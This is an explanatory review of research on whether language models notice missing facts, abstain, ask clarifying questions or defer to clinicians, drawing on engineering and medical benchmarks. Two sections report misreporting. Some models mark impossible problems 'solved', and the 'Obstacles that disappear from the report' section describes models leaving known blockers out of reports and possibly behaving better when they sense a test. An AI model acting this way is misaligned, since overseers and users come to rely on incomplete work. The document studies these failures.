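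These models are old, and current ones may do much better. But *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found a similar weakness in logic problems with several missing facts. When models had to choose how many facts were missing, they almost never chose "none" (0.6% of the time), but they often got the number wrong. They were even worse at identifying which facts they needed. The multiple-choice question was a strong hint that something was missing, so the 0.6% figure is weak evidence of whether a model would notice without being asked.

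Models with a limited number of questions also obtained more of the necessary facts when they asked the questions over several turns instead of all at once. This approach makes sense for the joist too, because the user does not need to check for rot if the stamp reads C16.

### Missing loads in design briefs

There is little direct evidence on whether models flag missing facts in engineering work, but developers of engineering tests recognise the problem. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of calculations for hypersonic heat shields, treats unstated assumptions as dangerous even when the final number is right. It prompts the model to list every given value and flag missing ones.

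*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides the most useful test of current models. Topology optimisation is a computer method for deciding where a part, such as a motor mount, needs material and where it can be hollow. The user has to specify where the part is supported and which forces act on it. Yang and Wang wrote 50 design briefs, of which 40 were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three were impossible. The models turned each brief into a specification for the design software. When a model could ask questions, a program with access to the intended design answered them.

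| Model | Questions allowed | Correct out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Any | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Only about its own assumptions | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Any | 46 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Only about its own assumptions | 47 | 3 | 5 |

When GPT-6.1 Sol could not ask questions, it guessed a missing fact in five of its six wrong specifications, as its instructions to make assumptions required. All six specifications still passed the automatic checks, because a guessed load works in the calculations as well as a real one. One mistake produced a part that deformed about 2.6 times as much under the intended load as it should have. Another left the part with almost nothing to carry the load.

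When GPT-6.1 Sol could ask questions, it got everything right, but only 14 of its 59 questions were about the seven incomplete briefs. The other 45 were about complete briefs. Nobody checked whether the briefs contained the answers to these questions, so some may have been reasonable requests for confirmation. Claude Opus 5.5 asked far fewer questions and guessed a missing load twice. Its other two errors came from mixing up units, which asking about a missing fact would not have prevented.

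Which model an engineer would prefer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 52 more questions and avoided two guessed loads, so its caution is worthwhile if one wrong load is worse than answering about 26 extra questions. For an aircraft bracket, it certainly would be. For a quick sketch, an engineer might find 59 questions intolerable, and people who are asked too many may stop reading them carefully. With only seven incomplete briefs, the difference in accuracy between the two models could also be due to chance. A human engineer would give less perfect answers than a program that knows the intended design.

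When GPT-6.1 Sol could ask only about values it had marked as assumed, it stopped asking questions about complete briefs, but three wrong specifications returned. A model can't reliably mark a value as assumed if it doesn't notice that it is making an assumption.

*Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) proposes a way to decide which questions are necessary. The software computes a design for each reading of an incomplete brief and tests every design against every reading. If one design is acceptable under all of them, nobody needs to ask about the missing detail. The same idea works for a new floor. With joists 0.3 m apart instead of 0.4 m, the stress at 5 kPa would be about 5.1 MPa, which is acceptable for both C16 and C24, so the builder would not need to know the grade. The method takes a lot of computation when there are many readings, since 18 already require 324 tests. It also works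 only for readings that somebody has thought to list.

### Noticing a problem and still reporting success

Measurements can also contradict each other, and a model then has to detect that at least one of them is wrong. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had one value or assumption changed to make it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge shows it has moved down by 2.84 mm.

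Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only two. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject 12 between them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model mentioned the contradiction and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still gave the status as "solved".

An engineer who reads the whole reply would see the warning, and by the definition used here the model has flagged the problem. But a flag is useful only if it reaches whoever acts on the answer, and software that reads only the status would pass the numbers on without the warning.

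The wording of the status made a large difference, as the label for abstaining did in medical exams. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems when the team offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Its results with the original wording varied widely. It rejected only 12 at about the same time, but had rejected between 23 and 29 in three earlier runs. However, Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 of the valid problems with the new wording, down from 29.

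In a related study, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design when the prompt asked only whether it was feasible. They had accepted some of the same designs when they had to produce a full answer. A company could add a separate feasibility check before the calculation, but the problems in this study contained the evidence needed to reject the designs. The same check would not find a rotten joist, because nothing in the joist's description contradicts anything else.

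### Photographs and sensor readings

A photograph of the joist might show the stamp and perhaps some rot, but not the end inside the wall. There seems to be no published test of whether models point out the parts of a structure that a photograph can't show, and inspection systems are not always designed to do so. *Seeing the Unseen* (2025) describes a system that asks a vision-language model about visible damage on wind turbine blades and converts its reply into a yes or no. The system also keeps the full text, but a maintenance program that uses only the yes or no can't distinguish a sound blade from one whose damaged side faced away from the camera.

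Models may also report what is usually present instead of what an image shows. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested vision-language models on images in which an essential part of an object was missing, and found that they often reported the part as visible. A model that makes this mistake could overlook a missing bolt during an inspection. The mistake resembles the one in *ClinDet-Bench*, where models filled in plausible values for missing findings.

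Sensors have a similar problem, since the absence of an alarm may mean that the machine is healthy or that the sensor is faulty. *Industrial Tokenization for LLM-Based Health Intelligence* (2026) describes a gearbox whose monitoring system reports no fault even though the signal is badly distorted. The system classifies this result as unreliable, and the language model has to explain whether it can count as evidence that the gearbox is healthy. This division of work is sensible because ordinary software can measure distortion. But the example only demonstrates the system, and the language model apparently didn't have to detect the distortion itself.

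A more thorough test of fault diagnosis uses a simulated espresso machine. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) gave 12 models the readings of all eight sensors and asked them to identify the fault. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on its first guess 61.1% of the time. After a wrong guess, a model could run a test or maintenance step, such as measuring the pressure with a sealed basket, and take another reading.

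The models received every reading at the start and had to guess at every turn, so the test doesn't measure whether they flag missing measurements. A wrong guess only used up a turn, whereas in a real kitchen it could mean paying for a heating element the machine did not need. The results do suggest that inconsistent guesses are a warning sign. When a model's first guesses varied a lot between repeated attempts, it needed 4.9 turns on average to find the fault, compared with 2.5 when they were more consistent. A repair assistant could therefore diagnose the machine several times and, if the answers differ, request another measurement before recommending a new part. This would not help if the model made the same wrong assumption every time.

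## Why do models answer anyway, and what reduces it?

The eight models in *ClinDet-Bench* could check whether the available information already settled a clinical score, but they mostly did so only when a prompt told them how. Premature judgment is therefore at least partly a habit, and it could have several causes. Models learn from text in which questions usually get answers. Tests and training reward right answers but rarely reward abstaining. People may prefer definite replies. Models that reason step by step can also fill gaps with assumptions.

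Much of the evidence on these causes comes from *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often they abstained when they should have.

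The results varied widely between datasets. Some models abstained almost every time on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on the medical questions from *MediQ*. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion. The LLM judge was right in 88% of the cases that people checked, so small differences between models mean little.

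### Is it a habit from the training text?

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Exam questions in that text usually come with answers, and people who can't answer a forum question usually don't reply. A model that continues such text therefore tends to give an answer, even when the question doesn't contain enough information.

If this were the whole explanation, later training should not make things worse. *AbstentionBench* tested this with Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stages were:

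1. Pretraining, which produced the base model, Llama 3.1.
2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good replies.
3. Preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies.
4. Reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The second and third stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on questions that leave out a fact needed to answer them, which is the kind that matters for unobserved information. On these, the later models abstained less than the base model, and abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the example replies covered too few questions of this kind.

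Base models often ramble, so the judge may have counted some replies as abstention only because they never reached an answer. But the drop in abstention suggests that the habit of answering without the facts comes partly from later training.

### Do rewards favour guessing?

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is.

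A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each costs c points, guessing earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > c/(1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold is 75%.

The same arithmetic applies to training. In the last stage of Tülu 3's training, the model was rewarded for correct answers to questions that all had one, so abstaining never earned a reward. The model got worse at abstaining during that stage. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the reward may have caused the decline, but did not test this by repeating the training with a different reward.

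*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* comes closer to such an experiment. One condition still rewarded only correct responses, but about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct. Abstention improved significantly. So a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing when all the training questions have answers, but not necessarily when some are unanswerable.

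### Do people prefer definite replies?

A user with a stomach ache may well prefer "it's probably indigestion" to a list of things nobody has checked. If the people who compare replies during training feel the same way, preference training will teach models to sound sure.

The Tülu 3 results give this explanation little support, because abstention on most kinds of question tended to improve during preference training. But one set of preference data can't show what people generally like, and another company's data may have had the opposite effect. A more direct test would be to ask patients to choose between a definite and a conditional answer to the same message.

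### Reasoning that fills the gap

*AbstentionBench* compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary versions they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, even though step-by-step reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect missing information. At least one of them, s1.1, had nevertheless become better at answering questions that had answers. Abstention also fell in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest.

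Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining. On one set of unanswerable maths problems, it abstained less as its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Results for o1 were mixed.

Both reasoning models had learned largely by imitating reasoning that other models had written. The comparison therefore shows that the habit can pass from one model to another through examples, but unlike the Tülu comparison, it doesn't directly test the effect of rewards.

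The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. In other cases, they made up the missing fact. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* describes how a model that needs the number of students on a campus may write down a common figure and calculate with it. The models in *ClinDet-Bench* did the same with missing blood values. People also make assumptions, but of a different kind. When asked who the prime minister is, for example, they may name the one in their own country.

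Newer open models show similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. The researchers attribute this to reasoning training, which is plausible, but part of the gap could come from reasoning models getting better at answering. The two versions of a model may also differ in other parts of their training.

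Some stronger models have the problem as well, such as GPT-6 Sol, which rarely abstained on MetaMedQA in September 2026.

### Do models know that a problem has no answer?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models often recognise that a problem is unanswerable but fail to say so. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number or leaving an operation undefined. They instructed the models to write "I don't know" if information was missing.

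R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems in the final test and made up an answer to 28%. On the other 55%, it kept reasoning until it reached the length limit, often returning repeatedly to the same doubt. Recognising that something is wrong and deciding to stop seem to be separate steps.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of recognition in two ways. First, they interrupted the reasoning, for example wherever the model had written "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. The models could then say "I don't know" in more than half of the cases where the reasoning had run on without end, but less often in cases where they had made up an answer. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models could often explain it correctly.

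That last question tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, so a model that then finds the defect may not have noticed it without the hint. Asking the same question about answerable problems would show how often models invent a defect.

The other method was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The procedure was as follows:

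1. Collect 2,000 pairs of problems, one answerable and one unanswerable, and let the model reason about each.
2. Record the activations at 1,000 randomly chosen tokens in each piece of reasoning.
3. Train the probe to find a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two kinds of problem.
4. For a new problem, average the probe's predictions over the reasoning so far. If the average is above 0.5, classify the problem as unanswerable.

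The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two kinds of problem were equally common.

This shows that the activations contain information about whether a problem has an answer, but it doesn't show where that information comes from. By the end, the model may have written that the problem seems to be missing something, and the probe may be reacting to that sentence. The probe could also have learned the style of the altered problems, since it was trained and tested on problems from the same collection. A program given only the words of each problem, like the one that did so well on AbstainEQA, would be a useful comparison.

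One result suggests that the probe detects more than the models' answers reveal when they are asked. Liu and colleagues used either the probe or the model's own interim answer of "I don't know" to decide when to urge it to abstain. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 74% of unanswerable problems with the probe, compared with 42% with its interim answers. Its accuracy on answerable problems was about the same in both cases.

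But when the models went on to fail, they were also less confident in "I don't know" and gave that answer at fewer of the interruptions. At the points where the probe signalled an unanswerable problem, R1-Distill-Llama-8B would have answered "I don't know" only 30% of the time. This looks more like suspicion than knowledge. So "err knowingly" is too strong, but there is good support for the narrower claim that models often have the information they need to abstain and don't use it.

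*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* supports it without a probe. On unanswerable questions, the models wrote down what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on.

### Telling the model to be careful

Almost anything that encourages abstention will raise the abstention rate on unanswerable questions. A remedy improves *discrimination* only if it raises that rate more than the rate on questions the model can answer. Otherwise, it only makes the model more cautious.

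The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *AbstentionBench* added a system prompt, a standing instruction from the company that runs the model, describing the situations that call for abstention. Both ordinary and reasoning models became better at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they should not. They abstained more often when they should have, and the share of their abstentions that were justified did not fall significantly.

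The prompts in AbstainEQA, by contrast, mostly just made the models more cautious. The questions may explain part of the difference. *AbstentionBench* created some of its unanswerable problems by deleting everything before the final question, so many are easy to recognise once a model checks for them. Missing information is rarely so obvious in a message about a stomach ache.

Prompts seem to work best when they give the model something specific to check, such as the scoring rule in *ClinDet-Bench*.

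*AbstentionBench* expresses doubt that a prompt can fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. That may be right for the older models it tested, but it makes little difference to a user whether a model identifies the missing temperature by itself or because of a standing instruction to check.

### Training on examples of abstention

Supervised training can teach a model to abstain without being prompted to. The drop in Tülu 3 suggests that the training examples should include more questions with missing facts. *AbstentionBench* recommends this but does not test it.

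A model may learn what unanswerable questions look like instead of checking whether the necessary fact is present, as the fine-tuned models in AbstainEQA did. Training on matched pairs makes this shortcut harder to learn. Suppose one question is whether a floor of C24 joists can carry 5 kPa, and the other is the same but leaves out the grade. The word "joist" then doesn't predict whether the question can be answered, so the model has to check for the grade.

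A model trained only on paired questions, with and without the joist grade, could learn to abstain whenever the grade is missing. This would improve its score on the pairs but make it too cautious about real floors, where the grade doesn't always change the answer. At 2 kPa, for example, joists of either grade are strong enough. The examples should therefore also include questions that omit the grade but can still be answered.

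### Changing the reward

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* first tested whether people could tell if maths and common-sense questions had a definite answer. It recruited 126 participants and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. They did well on both answerable and unanswerable questions, though better on the answerable ones, and spent about as long on each kind. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, and wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

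This led to a reward called SURE (sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency), which penalises a model for reasoning on after it has noticed a gap. Training works like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question.
2. A judge model marks each reply as right (acc = 1) or wrong (acc = 0). If the question is unanswerable, abstaining is right, and a request for clarification can count as abstaining.
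3. The judge reads the reasoning piece by piece and finds the first sentence that states that necessary information is missing. If this is sentence k out of n, the share of the reasoning that came afterwards is e = (n − k)/n.
4. The reply earns r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × e.
5. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

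Suppose the model writes three replies to the joist question that omits the grade, and each notes the missing grade in its tenth sentence. The first reply abstains after 12 sentences, so e = 2/12 and r = 0.92. The second abstains after 40, so e = 30/40 and r = 0.63. The third is also 40 sentences long, but it assumes C24 and answers "yes", which scores 0.13. The average is 0.56, so training would strongly encourage the first reply, slightly encourage the second and discourage the third.

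A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, since that increases k. The researchers checked for this and found that the first mention stayed in roughly the same place in the three models with about 4 billion parameters and moved earlier in the one with 8 billion.

The table compares SURE with two simpler rewards, averaged over the four models.

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable | Tokens of reasoning, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
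|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Right or wrong only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Right or wrong, minus a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions. With SURE, the average gain was 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results, but 14.7% according to its summary. The title slightly overstates the role of efficiency, because the right-or-wrong reward also improved abstention. The clearest benefit of the extra term is that the models reason much less, without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty causes.

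A gain of 17.5 points for a 3-point loss in accuracy suggests that the model got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But the loss in accuracy can understate how much more cautious the model became, because abstaining on an answerable question it would otherwise have got wrong leaves its accuracy unchanged.

The test questions also came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions. One benchmark pairs each unanswerable question with an ordinary one that differs only by a missing number, which makes it hard to succeed by recognising a style, but the other has no such pairs. The prompt included a warning in both training and testing that information might be missing, so the results don't show what the models would do in an ordinary chat.

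This reward would be harder to use in medicine because someone has to label each training question as answerable or not, which is straightforward only for point scores like CURB-65.

The best reply may also need more reasoning after the model has found the gap. If a user has a stomach ache and their temperature is unknown, the model still has to work out which symptoms would make it an emergency and tell them. SURE penalises useful planning after the gap as heavily as repetition of the same length. A medical version should penalise only the repetition.

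### Acting on internal signals

A company can monitor a model's activations during reasoning instead of retraining the model. Liu and colleagues ran their probe at the end of each segment of reasoning. If the probe classified the problem as likely to be unanswerable, the system inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and to write "I don't know" if anything was missing. The system could also end the reasoning early.

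The table shows the percentage of unanswerable problems on which each model abstained, and the percentage of answerable ones it solved. Each group had 284 problems.

| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, with probe | Solved, before | Solved, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 | 74 | 70 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37 | 74 | 70 | 68 |
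| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 75 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 | 78 | 67 | 65 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on the answerable problems fell by at most about three. This is stronger evidence than most prompts have produced that models got better at telling unanswerable problems from answerable ones. The models usually gave the right reason as well. R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly explained what was wrong with 53% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14%, so most of its abstentions also usefully identified the flaw.

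Stopping the reasoning early was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues did this without inserting the instruction, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made up answers to 35% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 25% when they did not intervene. Cutting the reasoning short may just lead the model to guess sooner.

The method requires access to a model's activations, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. The company that runs the model could use it, but would first need a probe that works on medical conversations. A probe trained on maths problems with deleted numbers may not detect a missing blood pressure reading, because the deleted number makes the calculation impossible, while the missing reading leaves a triage decision possible but less safe.

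### Obstacles that disappear from the report

In all of these tests, the gap is in the question. An AI agent that works on a task for hours can also find a gap partway through, for example when a file it needs doesn't exist. It then has to tell the user about the gap at the end.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra had. On most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, they did about as well as the older model. According to the summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models left out obstacles they knew about. Being better at noticing gaps would therefore not have prevented the omissions.

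OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Whether or not "deception" is the right word, somebody ends up relying on incomplete work, just as when models marked impossible engineering problems as "solved".

OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests that a specific instruction can change what a model reports without retraining. But the omission rate alone doesn't measure whether the reports became better or only longer. An agent that lists every trivial difficulty will never omit a missing file, but its user may stop reading before they get to it. Companies that use the model in their own software would have to write similar instructions themselves.

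Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, it could fail to report them more often in everyday work than the tests suggest.

OpenAI's stated aim is close to the value-of-information rule. Its page about GPT-6 Astra describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes sensible assumptions about minor matters and waits on important ones. This is the company's own description, and the approach depends on the model judging correctly which gaps are routine. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, asked many questions about engineering briefs that were already complete, which suggests that this may be difficult.

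## When should a system hand the case to someone who can examine?

A model that notices a missing fact can often ask the user for it, but the user can't always supply it. For example, few people can tell whether their own belly is rigid. The model can hand the case to someone who can check, but this takes time and may fill a clinic with people who didn't need to come. Long before chatbots existed, engineers had worked out when a machine should hand over a decision.

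### Chow's rule

The best-known rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. A machine that can't tell whether a smudged character is a 3 or an 8 can leave it to a person. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and abstaining cost d. If the most likely answer has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should abstain when

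1 − p > d.

If d is 0.1, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

In triage, some mistakes are much worse than others, so the rule has to compare average losses instead of error rates. In the earlier example of a stomach ache with a 10% chance of being an emergency, the average loss is 0.9 for going to the emergency department and 5 for staying at home, where a needless trip counts as 1. If the delay and staff time involved in handing the case over amount to a loss of 0.3, the model should hand it over, because 0.3 is less than 0.9.

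Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to abstaining no matter who takes over the case. That is reasonable when the task is to read a smudged character, which any clerk can do. But a nurse assessing a stomach ache can also be wrong, and how often she is wrong depends on whether she can touch the patient.

### Comparing the model with the person

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's 2018 paper on *learning to defer* describes a system that decides when to hand over a case by comparing its own expected loss with that of the person who would take over. It learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the person's decision.

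Mozannar and Sontag extended the method in 2020 by adding "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the right answer in every case, and the score of "defer" in cases the person got right. With enough data, and if all mistakes are equally bad, the model learns to defer when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

The table applies the comparison to the stomach ache. The nurse on the telephone has only the information the chatbot has and judges it equally well, so she also sends the user to the emergency department. The nurse in the room is the same person, but she can examine the user, and her examination is as accurate as that of the nurse next door in the earlier example.

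| Who decides | Loss from wrong decisions | Cost of handing over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Nurse on the telephone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Nurse in the room | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Chow's rule would recommend handing the case to a nurse whether the nurse is in the room or on the telephone, but the handover is worthwhile only if the nurse is in the room.

A system that learns when to defer can overestimate people's accuracy if the people in its training data could examine more than those it now defers to. Suppose the past cases come from a clinic where nurses examined every patient. The system learns that nurses are usually right about stomach aches, but not that they were right because they pressed on the belly. If a company then uses the system to pass cases to nurses on a telephone line, it will overestimate their accuracy and defer too often. The training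 data should therefore record what each person could examine as well as what they decided.

### When confidence misses the gap

Both methods rely on the model's own probabilities, so if a missing blood pressure reading doesn't lower the model's confidence, neither method will send the patient to someone who can take one.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested how confidence responds to missing evidence. Their system, Decision2Care, requests examinations and tests from a patient's record and gives a probability for each possible decision. They ran it on the records of 546 emergency admissions in Boston. They counted a case as handed to a clinician if the system's confidence in its diagnosis was below 0.70, but no clinician received the cases.

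The threshold separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones well. Decision2Care kept 269 cases and diagnosed 265 of them correctly. It handed over the other 277, which included 67 of its 71 mistakes, but its diagnosis was already correct in about three quarters of them.

Confidence also fell when the researchers withheld the patient's history. Accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 59.4%, but the system kept only 35.1% of cases, down from 49.7%, and 97.5% of the diagnoses it kept were still correct. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, the system kept only 4.2% of cases, but about one in six of those diagnoses was wrong.

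These results are encouraging for cases with a missing history but are a weak test of missing vital signs. Removing the vital signs or the examination findings changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, whereas removing the CT report lowered it by 24.4 points among patients who had one. Hospital patients with a scan can be diagnosed without a pulse reading, but a user at home has no scan, so the pulse may matter much more.

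In one of the four confident mistakes, a missing test result made the system more confident. The patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system never ordered the blood test for pancreatic enzymes. After reading a scan report, it diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder and was confident enough to keep the case. When Bao and colleagues added the enzyme result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed the same, but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough that the case would have gone to a clinician.

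Confidence in a diagnosis is also the wrong basis for some decisions. Suppose a model assigns one user a 60% probability of a cold and a 40% probability of mild flu, and the advice is the same for both. It assigns another user a 95% probability of indigestion and a 5% probability of a perforated ulcer. A system that hands over cases below 70% confidence would hand over the first user and keep the second. A better guide would be the value of the information an examination would add.

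### A threshold in telemedicine

Saenz and colleagues evaluated an autonomous primary care system on telemedicine patients in 2026. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, who review the study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters above a confidence threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Below that threshold, agreement was 87.0%.

Disagreement was about three and a half times as common below the threshold (13.0%) as above it (3.7%). The threshold also held back 82.1% of the diagnoses that later proved unrelated to the true one. It therefore identified riskier cases, although most of the diagnoses it held back agreed with the clinician's.

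The patients were easier to diagnose than those who might write to a chatbot. The study included only encounters about a single problem with a diagnosis definite enough for routine care. Sivanathan and colleagues object that this excluded the ambiguous patients before anybody tested the system. This is a serious weakness, because a deferral rule matters most for those patients.

Agreement with a telemedicine clinician is also an imperfect standard for deciding who needs an examination. The clinician couldn't press on the patient's belly either, so the system and the clinician could agree on indigestion and both miss appendicitis. A better standard would be the diagnosis made after an examination, or the patient's condition a few weeks later.

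### A clinic where everyone saw a doctor

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial of Google's medical chatbot AMIE with this kind of follow-up. In the trial, 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. It kept a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information to choose its questions, then suggested diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician.

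AMIE did not have to decide when to defer, because every patient already had an appointment. A physician also watched each chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, serious distress, possible clinical harm, or the patient's request.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats but interjected in three. One checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected a date. Zero stops is a good result, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, and AMIE sent nobody to the emergency department. The study therefore doesn't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency and hand it over.

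Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%. In blinded ratings, its diagnoses and the safety of its plans did not differ significantly from the clinicians', but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think this was probably partly because AMIE could not examine patients or see their medical records. For example, a doctor who has felt a soft belly can leave out several tests that AMIE would still have to suggest.

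A confidence threshold would have been a poor way to choose which of these patients to hand over. AMIE became more confident as the chats went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right, and its confidence was not associated with accuracy. These results contrast with Decision2Care's, so a company can't assume a threshold that works for one system will work for another. The two studies also measured confidence differently. Bao and colleagues asked their system for a probability, while Brodeur and colleagues had a language model extract probabilities from AMIE's written reasoning.

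The handover sometimes failed. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. These patients still saw a clinician, so the failure probably did little harm, but a system that defers an urgent case has to make sure somebody receives it.

The person who takes over may also trust the model too much. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of an AI assistant for clinicians in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The assistant gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and the clinicians fully or partly followed 59% of those recommendations, even though they could examine their patients. Follow-up found no lasting harm. It might help to send the clinician the missing facts first and the model's diagnosis only after the examination.

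Another approach is to let the model see and hear the patient. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with AI systems in 120 telehealth encounters, 30 in each of four groups. Physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses and the AI co-clinician scored 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the largest gaps was in asking about past illnesses and other symptoms, which doesn't require a camera.

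### Guidelines written for the telephone

Nurses who answer medical helplines have to triage patients every day without examining them. They use guidelines with questions that a caller can answer, starting with the most urgent problems. The first "yes" determines how soon the patient needs care and where.

In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 follow these guidelines. The model reads a nurse's notes, picks one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions. Ordinary code then finds the first "yes", so the model never chooses the level of urgency itself. The table shows results for 566 cases written by the publisher of the guidelines.

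| System | Correct | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 with the guideline text | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement comes from using the same guidelines that determined the right answers. GPT-5.2 on its own had to guess which of many detailed categories the publisher would choose. Still, ALLMTS shows which question led to each decision, so a nurse can check it easily.

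The main weakness of ALLMTS is that it treats any finding missing from the notes as absent. If the notes don't mention black vomit, it answers "no" to the question about black vomit, just as it would if the caller had said there was none. This worked well on cases written to contain the necessary details. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%, and clinical experts judged that those cases needed a clarifying question. Vera Zúñiga found the same problem with point scores, where treating missing findings as normal made patients look safer than they were.

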